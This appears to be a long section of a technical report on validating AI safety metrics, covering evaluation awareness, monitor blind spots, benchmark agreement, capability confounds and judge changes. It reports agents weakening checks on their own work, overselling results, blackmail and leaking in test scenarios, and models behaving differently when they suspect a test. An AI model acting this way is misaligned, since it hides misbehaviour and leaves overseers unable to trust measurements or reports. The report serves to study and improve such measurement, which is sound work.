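The monitor can also miss failures that its prompt doesn't describe. When OpenAI removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour in turn, the monitor rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at level 3, although it still rated 95% of them at level 2 or higher. A new kind of serious misbehaviour could therefore be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate, and the two would still match.

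### Evaluation awareness

Forecasts can also fail if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent strays outside its task in 2% of real sessions but in only 0.5% of sessions it believes are tests (invented figures). If it recognised every test, the forecast would be a quarter of the real rate.

Conventional tests are very easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour in tests and in real conversations, then asked which were which. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the test records as tests, depending on the kind of test. Obvious clues often gave the tests away, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The model also mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations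 as tests, no more often than real ones.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on this measure and the others.

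Newer models working as agents more often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect its own tendencies rather than an unrealistic simulation.

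Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Treating these as independent counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the reduction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Astra's awareness of being tested could be a better one. A rough check is to assume that Astra behaved well in every session where it suspected a test only because of that suspicion, and that those sessions were otherwise as risky as the rest. Dividing by 0.904, the share of sessions without suspicion, gives about 34 ÷ 0.904 ≈ 38 flags, still far below 73. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

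These calculations cover only suspicion that a model puts into words. They would also be too optimistic if Astra became suspicious mainly in the riskiest sessions, which seems plausible because a convenient opportunity to break a rule can look like a trap. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found explicit awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The problem also seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

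A company should measure awareness in its simulation and in real sessions with the same model and the same monitor. If the two awareness rates differ a lot, it should treat the forecast as a lower limit.

### Public coding sessions as a criterion

SWE-chat is a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, which avoid the problem of simulated tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, whose rubrics came up earlier, used an LLM judge to score sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research group behind the study. The judge looked for monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission, and overselling, where it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

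| | SWE-chat, any severity | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any severity | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

These rates are much higher than most of those for ChatGPT, and high enough to measure with a few thousand sessions. SWE-chat therefore looks useful for testing a safety metric on agents. A company could check whether a benchmark ranks several models in the same order as their rates in SWE-chat.

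The data can't yet support a fair comparison between the models. The judge found overselling in 62.2% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, but these samples are small and people used the models for different work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that a fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

One user also accounts for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half. This person's projects had detailed rules about code review, which gave agents more to break. Sessions by the same user, like replays of the same incident, are not independent, so an analyst should calculate the confidence interval by resampling users rather than sessions.

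Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, and monitor evasion was 21 times as common. The company's own rate could be closer to either source's, so for now SWE-chat is better suited to finding examples and testing a judge than to forecasting a rate.

It could become more useful if researchers restored the code behind each session and had several new models continue from the same point, as with WildChat. They would still have to compare the resulting forecasts with later real sessions, and the judge would often lack the context to tell how much damage an action did.

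### Failures too rare for a forecast

If a behaviour occurs at a rate p and the sessions are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 sessions without a case, the rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 conversations lower the limit to 0.003%. The limit is one-sided, so it's slightly lower than the two-sided Wilson limit used for the replays.

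The third hypothesis about GPT-5.4 relied on a stricter version of this calculation. The researchers had about 700,000 real conversations, in which a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least 10 times. They assumed that their automated search would find any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times. The search found none, which supports the hypothesis only if that assumption is right. The main evidence for the assumption is that the same search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

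Catastrophic failures may be far rarer still. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. Sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling would help, as it does when experts label traces, but not with a failure that depends on a tool the old model never had.

The coding agent's harmful incidents are also too rare for a small simulation to measure. To show that the rate was no higher than the invented figure used earlier, one incident in 5,000 sessions, the company would need about 15,000 sessions without an incident. It can forecast the rate of out-of-scope changes from far fewer sessions, but an accurate forecast would only show that it can predict its own metric. To learn whether that metric predicts harm, the company still has to compare the metric with incident records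 across several versions of the agent.

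## Comparing the metric with other safety and capability measures

While the company waits months for enough incidents to test its metric, it can check the metric's convergent and discriminant validity, meaning whether the metric agrees with measures of the same behaviour and differs from measures of other things.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod table, the standard way to organise comparisons between measures. Two scores can agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same method. The table helps separate these causes by comparing scores for each of several traits from each of several methods.

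Suppose the company measures two traits in 20 agents: keeping to the task and reporting honestly. A program scores the first by comparing each agent's changes with its task, and the second by comparing its final report with the log. An LLM judge also scores both traits. The table gives the correlations between the four scores, using invented figures. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| | Scope, program | Honesty, program | Scope, judge | Honesty, judge |
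|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, program | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty, program | 0.25 | (0.85) | | |
| Scope, judge | 0.70 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, judge | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The program and the judge work in different ways, but their scope scores correlate at 0.70, which is higher than any correlation between different traits. Their honesty scores correlate at only 0.35, while the judge's own scores for scope and honesty correlate at 0.60. A judge that gave well-written reports higher marks on everything would produce this pattern. The company could therefore use the judge's scope score with some confidence, but not its honesty score.

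Real benchmarks show similar method effects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. When they divided formats into LLM judges and all others, a shared format strongly predicted correlation (regression coefficient 0.53), while a shared concept had no detectable effect (−0.06). When they distinguished three formats, both mattered, but format had about twice the effect. All 56 benchmarks use single-turn prompts, so the size of the effect could differ for agents. Still, a company whose metric relies on an LLM judge should compare it with at least one measure that doesn't.

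### Predictions before correlations

It's easy to find a reason for almost any correlation after seeing it. The company should therefore write down which measures ought to agree with its metric, and how strongly, before it calculates anything. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Measure | Predicted correlation with keeping to the task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission violations in server logs | At least 0.6 | Nearly the same behaviour, recorded independently |
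| Honest reporting | 0 to 0.5 | A different trait that may share some causes |
| Resistance to prompt injection | −0.3 to 0.3 | A separate risk that needs an attacker |
| Share of coding tasks completed | −0.3 to 0.3 | The metric shouldn't mainly measure skill |

A prediction can also be of a negative correlation. Researchers built over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that refuse harmless requests, which tests of harmful compliance can't detect. Models that refuse more harmful requests might be expected to refuse more harmless ones too, and Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse correlation between scores on the two kinds of test.

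Wang and colleagues, whose audit of agent-safety benchmarks came up earlier, tried to check that their expectations didn't depend on their results. They gave seven language models neutral descriptions of four benchmarks and asked whether each one tests blocking harm or recognising risk. The answers matched the researchers' classification in 27 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had already seen the results when they defined the two categories. They also had no independent timestamps for their written plans, so they call all their analyses exploratory. A company can avoid both problems by filing its predictions with someone outside the project before it sees any results.

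Researchers should also state in their predictions whether higher or lower scores are safer on each measure. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI reports prompt-injection results as a robustness score, where higher is better, whereas a higher attack success rate is worse. Anyone who correlates the two without reversing one will get the wrong sign.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who catalogued the 40 agent-safety benchmarks, also ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests compliance with harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks constraints to hit a target. They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which compares more than two rankings at once. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

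W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Four unrelated rankings give about 0.25 on average, not zero.

Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), so random rankings would usually agree at least as well. The table shows the models with the largest reversals. Higher scores mean a model is less safe.

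| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ODCV-Bench score and tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

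W is less informative here than it looks because it covers only the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. Ten of those tied at zero on InjecAgent, so the result effectively depends on the other three benchmarks.

The AgentDojo scores also need checking because they may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for one version of the benchmark, describes security as avoiding the attacker's goal but adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets. If the score already counted successful attacks, subtracting it from one would make the safest models look the most vulnerable.

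A 100% attack success rate against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is surprising given other results. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), different attacks succeeded 10% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 8% against Claude Opus 4.6. Inspect Evals reports a rate of 8.5% on AgentDojo for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues consider the 100% rate genuine, partly because most of AgentDojo's workspaces rank the models alike, but the rankings would agree just as well if the scores were inverted.

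Whether the AgentDojo scores should be reversed could change the conclusion. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores with a correction for ties gives about 0.19, which is still no better than chance. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) and makes Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Li and colleagues released their experimental records, so someone could settle which direction is correct by reading a few runs. Until then, their experiment is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

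### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of disagreement. They compared R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm on 18 models. (For R-Judge they used specificity, because its headline score rewards always answering "unsafe".)

Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of +0.02. The correlation across the first seven models was −0.64, which had suggested that models that raised fewer false alarms were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

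A Spearman correlation of −0.64 across seven models is not statistically significant. If the models were ordered at random, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about 14% of the time. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass a two-sided 5% test.

For larger panels, a good approximation is

t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

With 18 models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if t is at least 2.12. A correlation of 0.47 just passes, with t = 0.47 × √(16 ÷ 0.779) ≈ 2.13. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of these sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

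The +0.02 estimate is also imprecise. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39. The larger panel shows that the apparent trade-off was unreliable, but it doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated.

The three benchmarks rank models differently, but a shortage of test items is unlikely to be the reason. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96. But they ran each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

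### Fragmented measurement or separate risks

Low agreement between benchmarks may reflect fragmentation, which Li and colleagues emphasise. Developers have built benchmarks with different attackers, environments and scoring rules, so which model looks safe depends on the benchmark. Alternatively, the benchmarks may measure separate risks, in which case there is no reason to expect a model that refuses to order a fake passport to also ignore instructions hidden in an email.

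*Adaptive Adversaries* gives an example of separate risks. In one evaluation, the same attacking model tried to manipulate each defender 60 times in each of several scenarios. The table shows how often it succeeded in two of those scenarios.

| Defender | Revealed a secret from the session | Accepted a false claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
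| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The attacker and the benchmark were the same throughout, so differences in measurement probably don't explain the reversal. Claude and Gemini have different weaknesses, and an average would hide both.

There is also evidence that benchmarks with the same stated target can disagree. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often correlate weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively, and that the same is true of bias benchmarks. If the benchmarks in each group do measure the same thing, differences between risks can't easily explain these results, although two developers may mean different things by "bias".

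The most useful comparison is therefore between two tests of the same risk. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection and should agree if both measure it well. But Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo scores for only five models, and nearly all of Li and colleagues' models tied on InjecAgent, so we can't tell from either study whether the two tests agree.

The company doesn't need to settle the general question. If the out-of-scope change rate disagreed with server logs of permission violations, the company would have a measurement problem. If it disagreed with a prompt-injection score, the company should report both without averaging them.

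### Safetywashing and general capability

Two safety measures can also agree because both reward general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it across a panel of chat models.

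MT-Bench, which was used to test alignment with human preferences, has language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

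In the 2026 results, the relationship between capability and safety depends on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, into a capability score for 21 models. This score had a correlation of +0.60 with task success (on 20 of the models) and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking in fictional workplace scenarios. More capable models therefore tended to blackmail and leak more. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 on an expanded panel of 40 models, so it may not be a general rule. The correlation with capability also depends on how a benchmark is scored. R-Judge's balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but its specificity had a correlation of only 0.16.

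Capability can distort a safety comparison, but models with similar capability can still carry different risks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public attack competition in which attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both models scored around 85% on GPQA.

### Removing capability from a rank correlation

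A partial rank correlation estimates how closely two measures agree after controlling for capability. The table applies it to the five invented versions of the coding agent. Rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Version | Capability | Keeping to the task | Permission test | Left over, task | Left over, permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
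| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

Keeping to the task and the permission test have a rank correlation of 0.70, but each also has one of 0.80 with capability. The analyst predicts each safety rank from the capability rank:

predicted rank = 3 + 0.8 × (capability rank − 3)

For version A, this gives 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. Its actual rank is 5 on both measures, so 1.2 is left over. The correlation between the two columns of leftovers is the partial correlation. A formula gives the same result directly:

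partial ρ = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Most of the agreement between the two measures therefore came from capability. Wang and colleagues rank the residuals again before correlating them, which would give a correlation of 0.30 here. Re-ranking made little difference on their real data, but a company should decide in advance whether to do it.

Adjusting for capability only removes the kind of capability that the analyst measured. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, so an agent's skill with tools could still affect both safety scores. If skilled agents make fewer dangerous mistakes, a metric that partly reflects skill can still predict incidents well. The company should therefore look at the unadjusted correlation when it wants to forecast accidents, and adjust for capability when it wants to know whether safety training worked.

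### AgentHarm and the jailbreak test

Wang and colleagues used this adjustment to compare the three benchmarks with results from separate tests. The jailbreak test put 50 forbidden requests into each of three jailbreak templates. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| Correlation after adjusting for capability | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
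| Task success | −0.09 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.72 |

Only AgentHarm's correlation of +0.72 with the jailbreak test stands out. Wang and colleagues resample whole developers, because models from the same developer aren't independent, and get a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had been very safe on AgentHarm, the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90 and include zero.

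Both tests score harmful compliance, so their results should agree. The correlation of +0.72 is convergent evidence about that behaviour only, and the weak correlation with blackmail and leaking (+0.13) does not support a broader claim about safety.

Both tests used OpenAI language models as graders, which could have increased their agreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation was still 0.67, so shared grading is probably not the main reason they agree.

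The choice of jailbreaks mattered more. With a single template, half of the 22 models tied because they refused every request, and the correlation was only 0.50. The company would have the same problem with a comparison test that nearly all its agents pass.

### What a non-significant result can show

None of the three safety scores had a significant association with task success after the adjustment. However, the interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to +0.23, which includes a very strong negative relationship, so this result doesn't establish discriminant validity, meaning that a safety score measures more than how well an agent does its job.

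With 18 models, a study has about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The chance reaches 80% when the true correlation is about 0.62. A study this small will therefore often find no significant association even when a substantial one exists.

To show that an association is weak, the company first has to define "weak", for instance as a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. The whole confidence interval then has to fall within that range. Even if the observed correlation were zero, this would take about 45 independent models. Few companies have that many versions of one agent, so most can only say that they haven't ruled out a link with capability.

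Unreliable scores make a weak correlation harder to interpret, because random error pushes correlations towards zero. Even random numbers would correlate weakly with capability and every other measure. A weak correlation is therefore informative only if the metric also correlates strongly with a measure it ought to match.

### WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll, whose forecasts of deployment rates from WildChat are discussed above, report the strongest published agreement between two safety measures. For this comparison, 15 models from four developers each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour, without a fixed list of categories.

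The metric's ranking of models closely matched the ranking based on published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that test for serious failures such as deception and undermining oversight. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

The agreement is too close to be plausibly due to chance, but it is surprising because the two tests look so different. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% of the samples were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals may largely determine Petri's overall score. Both tests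 would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would reveal little about serious failures.

Method effects are a third possibility, since Petri also uses a language model to score its conversations. Replacing the WildChat judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models (0.971), but both judges come from OpenAI and could share a bias towards its models. The matching of models is also somewhat uncertain, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names in the Petri data from release dates.

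A partial correlation could in principle separate safety from general quality, but it's too unstable when two measures are this closely correlated. Suppose the WildChat and Petri scores each had a correlation of 0.95 with a measure of general quality (an invented figure). The partial correlation would be 0.72, suggesting a strong shared safety signal. With correlations of 0.98 instead, it would be only 0.32. Nobody could measure general quality accurately enough with 11 models to tell these cases apart.

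A better test would use pairs of models that have the same general quality but differ in safety training, such as two versions of one model with equal scores for capability and ordinary errors. Researchers would score each pair on WildChat and on only the Petri scenarios that involve serious failures, with people or programs checking the results where possible. If WildChat and Petri share a safety signal, the same model in each pair should usually score as safer on both. If general quality explains the agreement, the results should match only about half the time. With 20 pairs, 15 or more matches would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

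Even a clear success would apply mainly to chat. A coding agent can answer every WildChat prompt well and still edit payroll's date file, so the company would need to repeat the test with pairs of agents doing real coding tasks.

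## Rechecking the metric when the benchmark or its judge changes

By the time the company has enough incidents to test its claim, its metric will probably have changed. Benchmark maintainers fix tasks, AI developers retire the models that companies use as judges, and engineers update the software that runs the agent. If the out-of-scope change rate then rises from 2% to 3%, the company has to find out whether the agent got worse or the measurement changed.

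### What can change under the same name

| Component | Example of a change | Possible effect on the out-of-scope change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Database migrations replace some billing fixes | Agents have more chances to alter shared data |
| Attacks | Hidden instructions become more persuasive | More agents leave their task when attacked |
| Environment | The sandbox starts to return permission errors | Agents look for workarounds |
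| Agent software | The time limit goes up | Agents that used to run out of time now reach the shared file |
| Judge | A different model reads the traces | The same action gets a different label |
| Scoring rule | Changes that the agent undoes no longer count | The billing trace goes from 1 to 0 |

Published benchmarks often change while keeping their names. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the US government's version of AgentDojo, fixed bugs, removed low-quality tasks and added attacks aimed at stealing data in bulk. The original has since adopted the new attacks and most of the fixes, so two "AgentDojo" scores from different dates may come from different tests. Even R-Judge, a static set of stored traces, has 569 records in its paper and 571 in the release that Wang and colleagues used. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies,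 graders and datasets change.

A version number shows when a benchmark has changed. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes how a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks labels each one with a number and a letter, such as 4-B. The number goes up after any change that could make new scores incomparable with old ones, including bug fixes and new prompts. The letter changes when users have to run the task differently but scores aren't affected.

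### Running the same models on both versions

Bridging means measuring the same models with the old and new versions of the benchmark or judge, so that a difference in scores can't be due to a difference in models. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of a machine-learning benchmark that raised its time limit to six minutes per sample. A newer model tested only after the change might score higher just because it had more time. The analyst can either rerun the old models on the new version or run the new models on the old one.

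For a safety metric, the full procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same models several times on both versions. Record the exact model versions, since a developer may update a model without renaming it.
2. Score all the stored traces with both judges. This requires no new agent runs.
3. Change the remaining components one at a time, starting from the old version.

Making six changes one at a time requires only six intermediate versions, compared with 64 for every possible combination. Two of these six versions, the ones that introduce the new judge and the new scoring rule, can use stored traces.

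Suppose the company changes both the tasks and the judge in a set of coding tests, then runs eight models five times on each version. The table gives each model's average out-of-scope change rate (all figures in this example are invented).

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% |
| B | 5% | 7% |
| C | 9% | 14% |
| D | 10% | 13% |
| E | 15% | 25% |
| F | 16% | 24% |
| G | 22% | 43% |
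| H | 30% | 35% |

Eight models make 28 pairs. Four pairs reverse (A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H) and the other 24 keep their order, so Kendall's tau is

τ = (24 − 4) ÷ 28 ≈ 0.71

The average rate also rises from 13.9% to 21.1%. To see how much of the rise comes from the judge, the company scores the old traces with the new judge. If the average is 16.9%, the judge accounts for 3.0 points and the tasks for the other 4.2. The company should also score the new traces with the old judge. An average of 18.1% would mean the new judge adds 3.0 points on both sets of tasks. An average of 20% would mean it adds only about one point on the new tasks, so no single correction would work for both sets.

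### Telling reversals from noise

Repeated runs show how much a model's score varies when nothing has changed. If the standard deviation between runs of the whole test set is 2 percentage points, an average of five runs has a standard error of 2 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.9 points. The difference between two models' five-run averages then has a standard error of 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.3 points. A gap of less than about 2.5 points, or two standard errors, could easily be noise.

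The pairs A–B, C–D and E–F differ by only one point in each version, so their reversals mean little. Even if the true gap were one point in the same direction both times, the two versions would disagree about the order roughly a third of the time. G and H are eight points apart in both versions, but in opposite directions, so their reversal is almost certainly real. If G is still safer than H when the new judge scores the old traces, the new tasks probably caused the reversal. The company can then add those tasks in groups to find the ones that G handles badly.

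Rerunning identical prompts captures only one kind of instability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated runs of one prompt from stability across prompts that differ only in details that shouldn't matter. An agent might behave the same way in every run but differently after someone renames a folder. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, suggest testing this by paraphrasing requests, renaming items, shifting dates and adding irrelevant context. The company could make a copy of its old tests with these changes. If the changes alone reversed four pairs, a new release that also reversed four would be no cause for concern.

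### Why rankings can hold while rates shift

A new judge can change every model's observed rate without changing the ranking. Under the earlier formula for a judge's errors, a model with a higher true rate always gets a higher observed rate if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 1.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | First model | Second model |
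|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.85 | 0.99 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| New | 0.95 | 0.95 | 8.6% | 12.2% |

Both judges rate the first model as safer. But if the company refuses to release any model with a rate above 10%, the second model passes with the old judge and fails with the new one. A ranking is therefore more likely than a release decision based on a threshold to stay the same when the judge changes. The ranking can still change if the judge makes more errors on some models than on others.

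*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports this pattern for six models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Across 12 versions of the judge's prompt, the average tau between rankings was 0.89, so the rankings from two prompts differed on the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models on average. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, but the measured rate of harmful answers to copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points. Every prompt was tested on the same set of model answers, so the study doesn't show how much the ranking would vary with new answers.

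### Evidence from changed judges and scoring rules

When Sheahan and Carroll switched their WildChat judge from one OpenAI model to another, 5 of the 105 pairs of models swapped order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.90. Models moved half a position in the ranking on average. This is reassuring for rankings, but the judges scored chat replies, not agent traces, and Sheahan and Carroll don't report how much the absolute rates changed.

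Wang and colleagues compared judges from different developers. On their blackmail and leaking test, the scores from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.97 across models. On the jailbreak test, the correlation between the scores from a Gemini judge and GPT-4o was 0.98. For AgentHarm, they used a Gemini judge to measure refusals instead of how much of each harmful task the agent completed, and the correlation with the official score was only 0.69. The lower correlation was probably due more to the change in what was measured than to the change of judge.

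Changing the scoring rule can change a model's rank considerably, even when no judge is involved. GPT-4.1-nano ranks second of 22 models on InjecAgent if the analyst ignores invalid outputs, but eighth if the analyst counts them as successful attacks.

### Evidence from changed tasks and attacks

AgentDojo has several workspaces, such as banking and travel, each with its own tasks and tools. Comparing model rankings between workspaces gives an idea of how the rankings change when the tasks change but the rest of the benchmark stays the same. Li and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.76 to 0.92 between the rankings in four workspaces. Without ties, that would mean 88% to 96% of model pairs were in the same order. The possible inversion of their AgentDojo scores wouldn't change these values, because it would affect every workspace alike.

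A fifth workspace agreed much less with the others, at about 0.38, but only five models completed it. Five models make ten pairs, so reversing one more pair would lower tau by 0.2.

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets the same score, which makes it unable to rank them. InjecAgent has a base setting and an enhanced one with stronger attacks. Li and colleagues used the enhanced setting because attacks in the base setting almost never succeeded against most of the models they tested. Even in the enhanced setting, 10 of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, so the benchmark couldn't order 45 of the 66 possible pairs of models.

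The tied models may still differ. Each faced only 50 attacks, so a model with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. An analyst would need about 760 independent cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 1% and 3%. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, but many are variations of the same attacks. Adding harder attacks would help more than just adding cases, and the company should keep some of the old attacks so that it can compare scores between the two versions.

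The most worrying result about changed tasks concerns task performance, not safety. Patel and colleagues report on a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers scored agents on public tasks and later on hidden ones. In the execution track, the public and hidden rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.13, based on only 13 teams. The 95% interval, −0.64 to +0.45, excludes close agreement between the rankings but not a moderate correlation.

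*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the competition's own report, calls the public execution scores "essentially uninformative", but there were too few teams to support so strong a conclusion. The planning track's ranking held up better, with a correlation of 0.62 in that report and 0.69 across 20 teams in the later paper by Patel and colleagues. Hidden planning scores were still 11.3 points lower on average than public ones. The public scores were also nearly saturated, with only eight different values among the 20 teams.

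The teams could tune their agents to the public tasks, which may explain why these rankings held up less well than those in AgentDojo's workspaces. A company that uses its safety tests to improve an agent could have the same problem, so it should keep some tests hidden from the agent's developers.

### Two pipelines for the same scenarios

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested what happens when two teams build the same evaluation separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 ordinary office tasks, such as sending a customer a delivery update without revealing the supplier. Both institutes used the same three agent models, scoring criteria and judge model, but each built its own software and tools. The table shows the results for the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model in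 each institute's pipeline.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Model B was the safest in both pipelines, while A and C swapped places. That swap could easily be noise, because the gap between them was about 3 points in one pipeline and 9 in the other, with a standard error of about 9 points in each.

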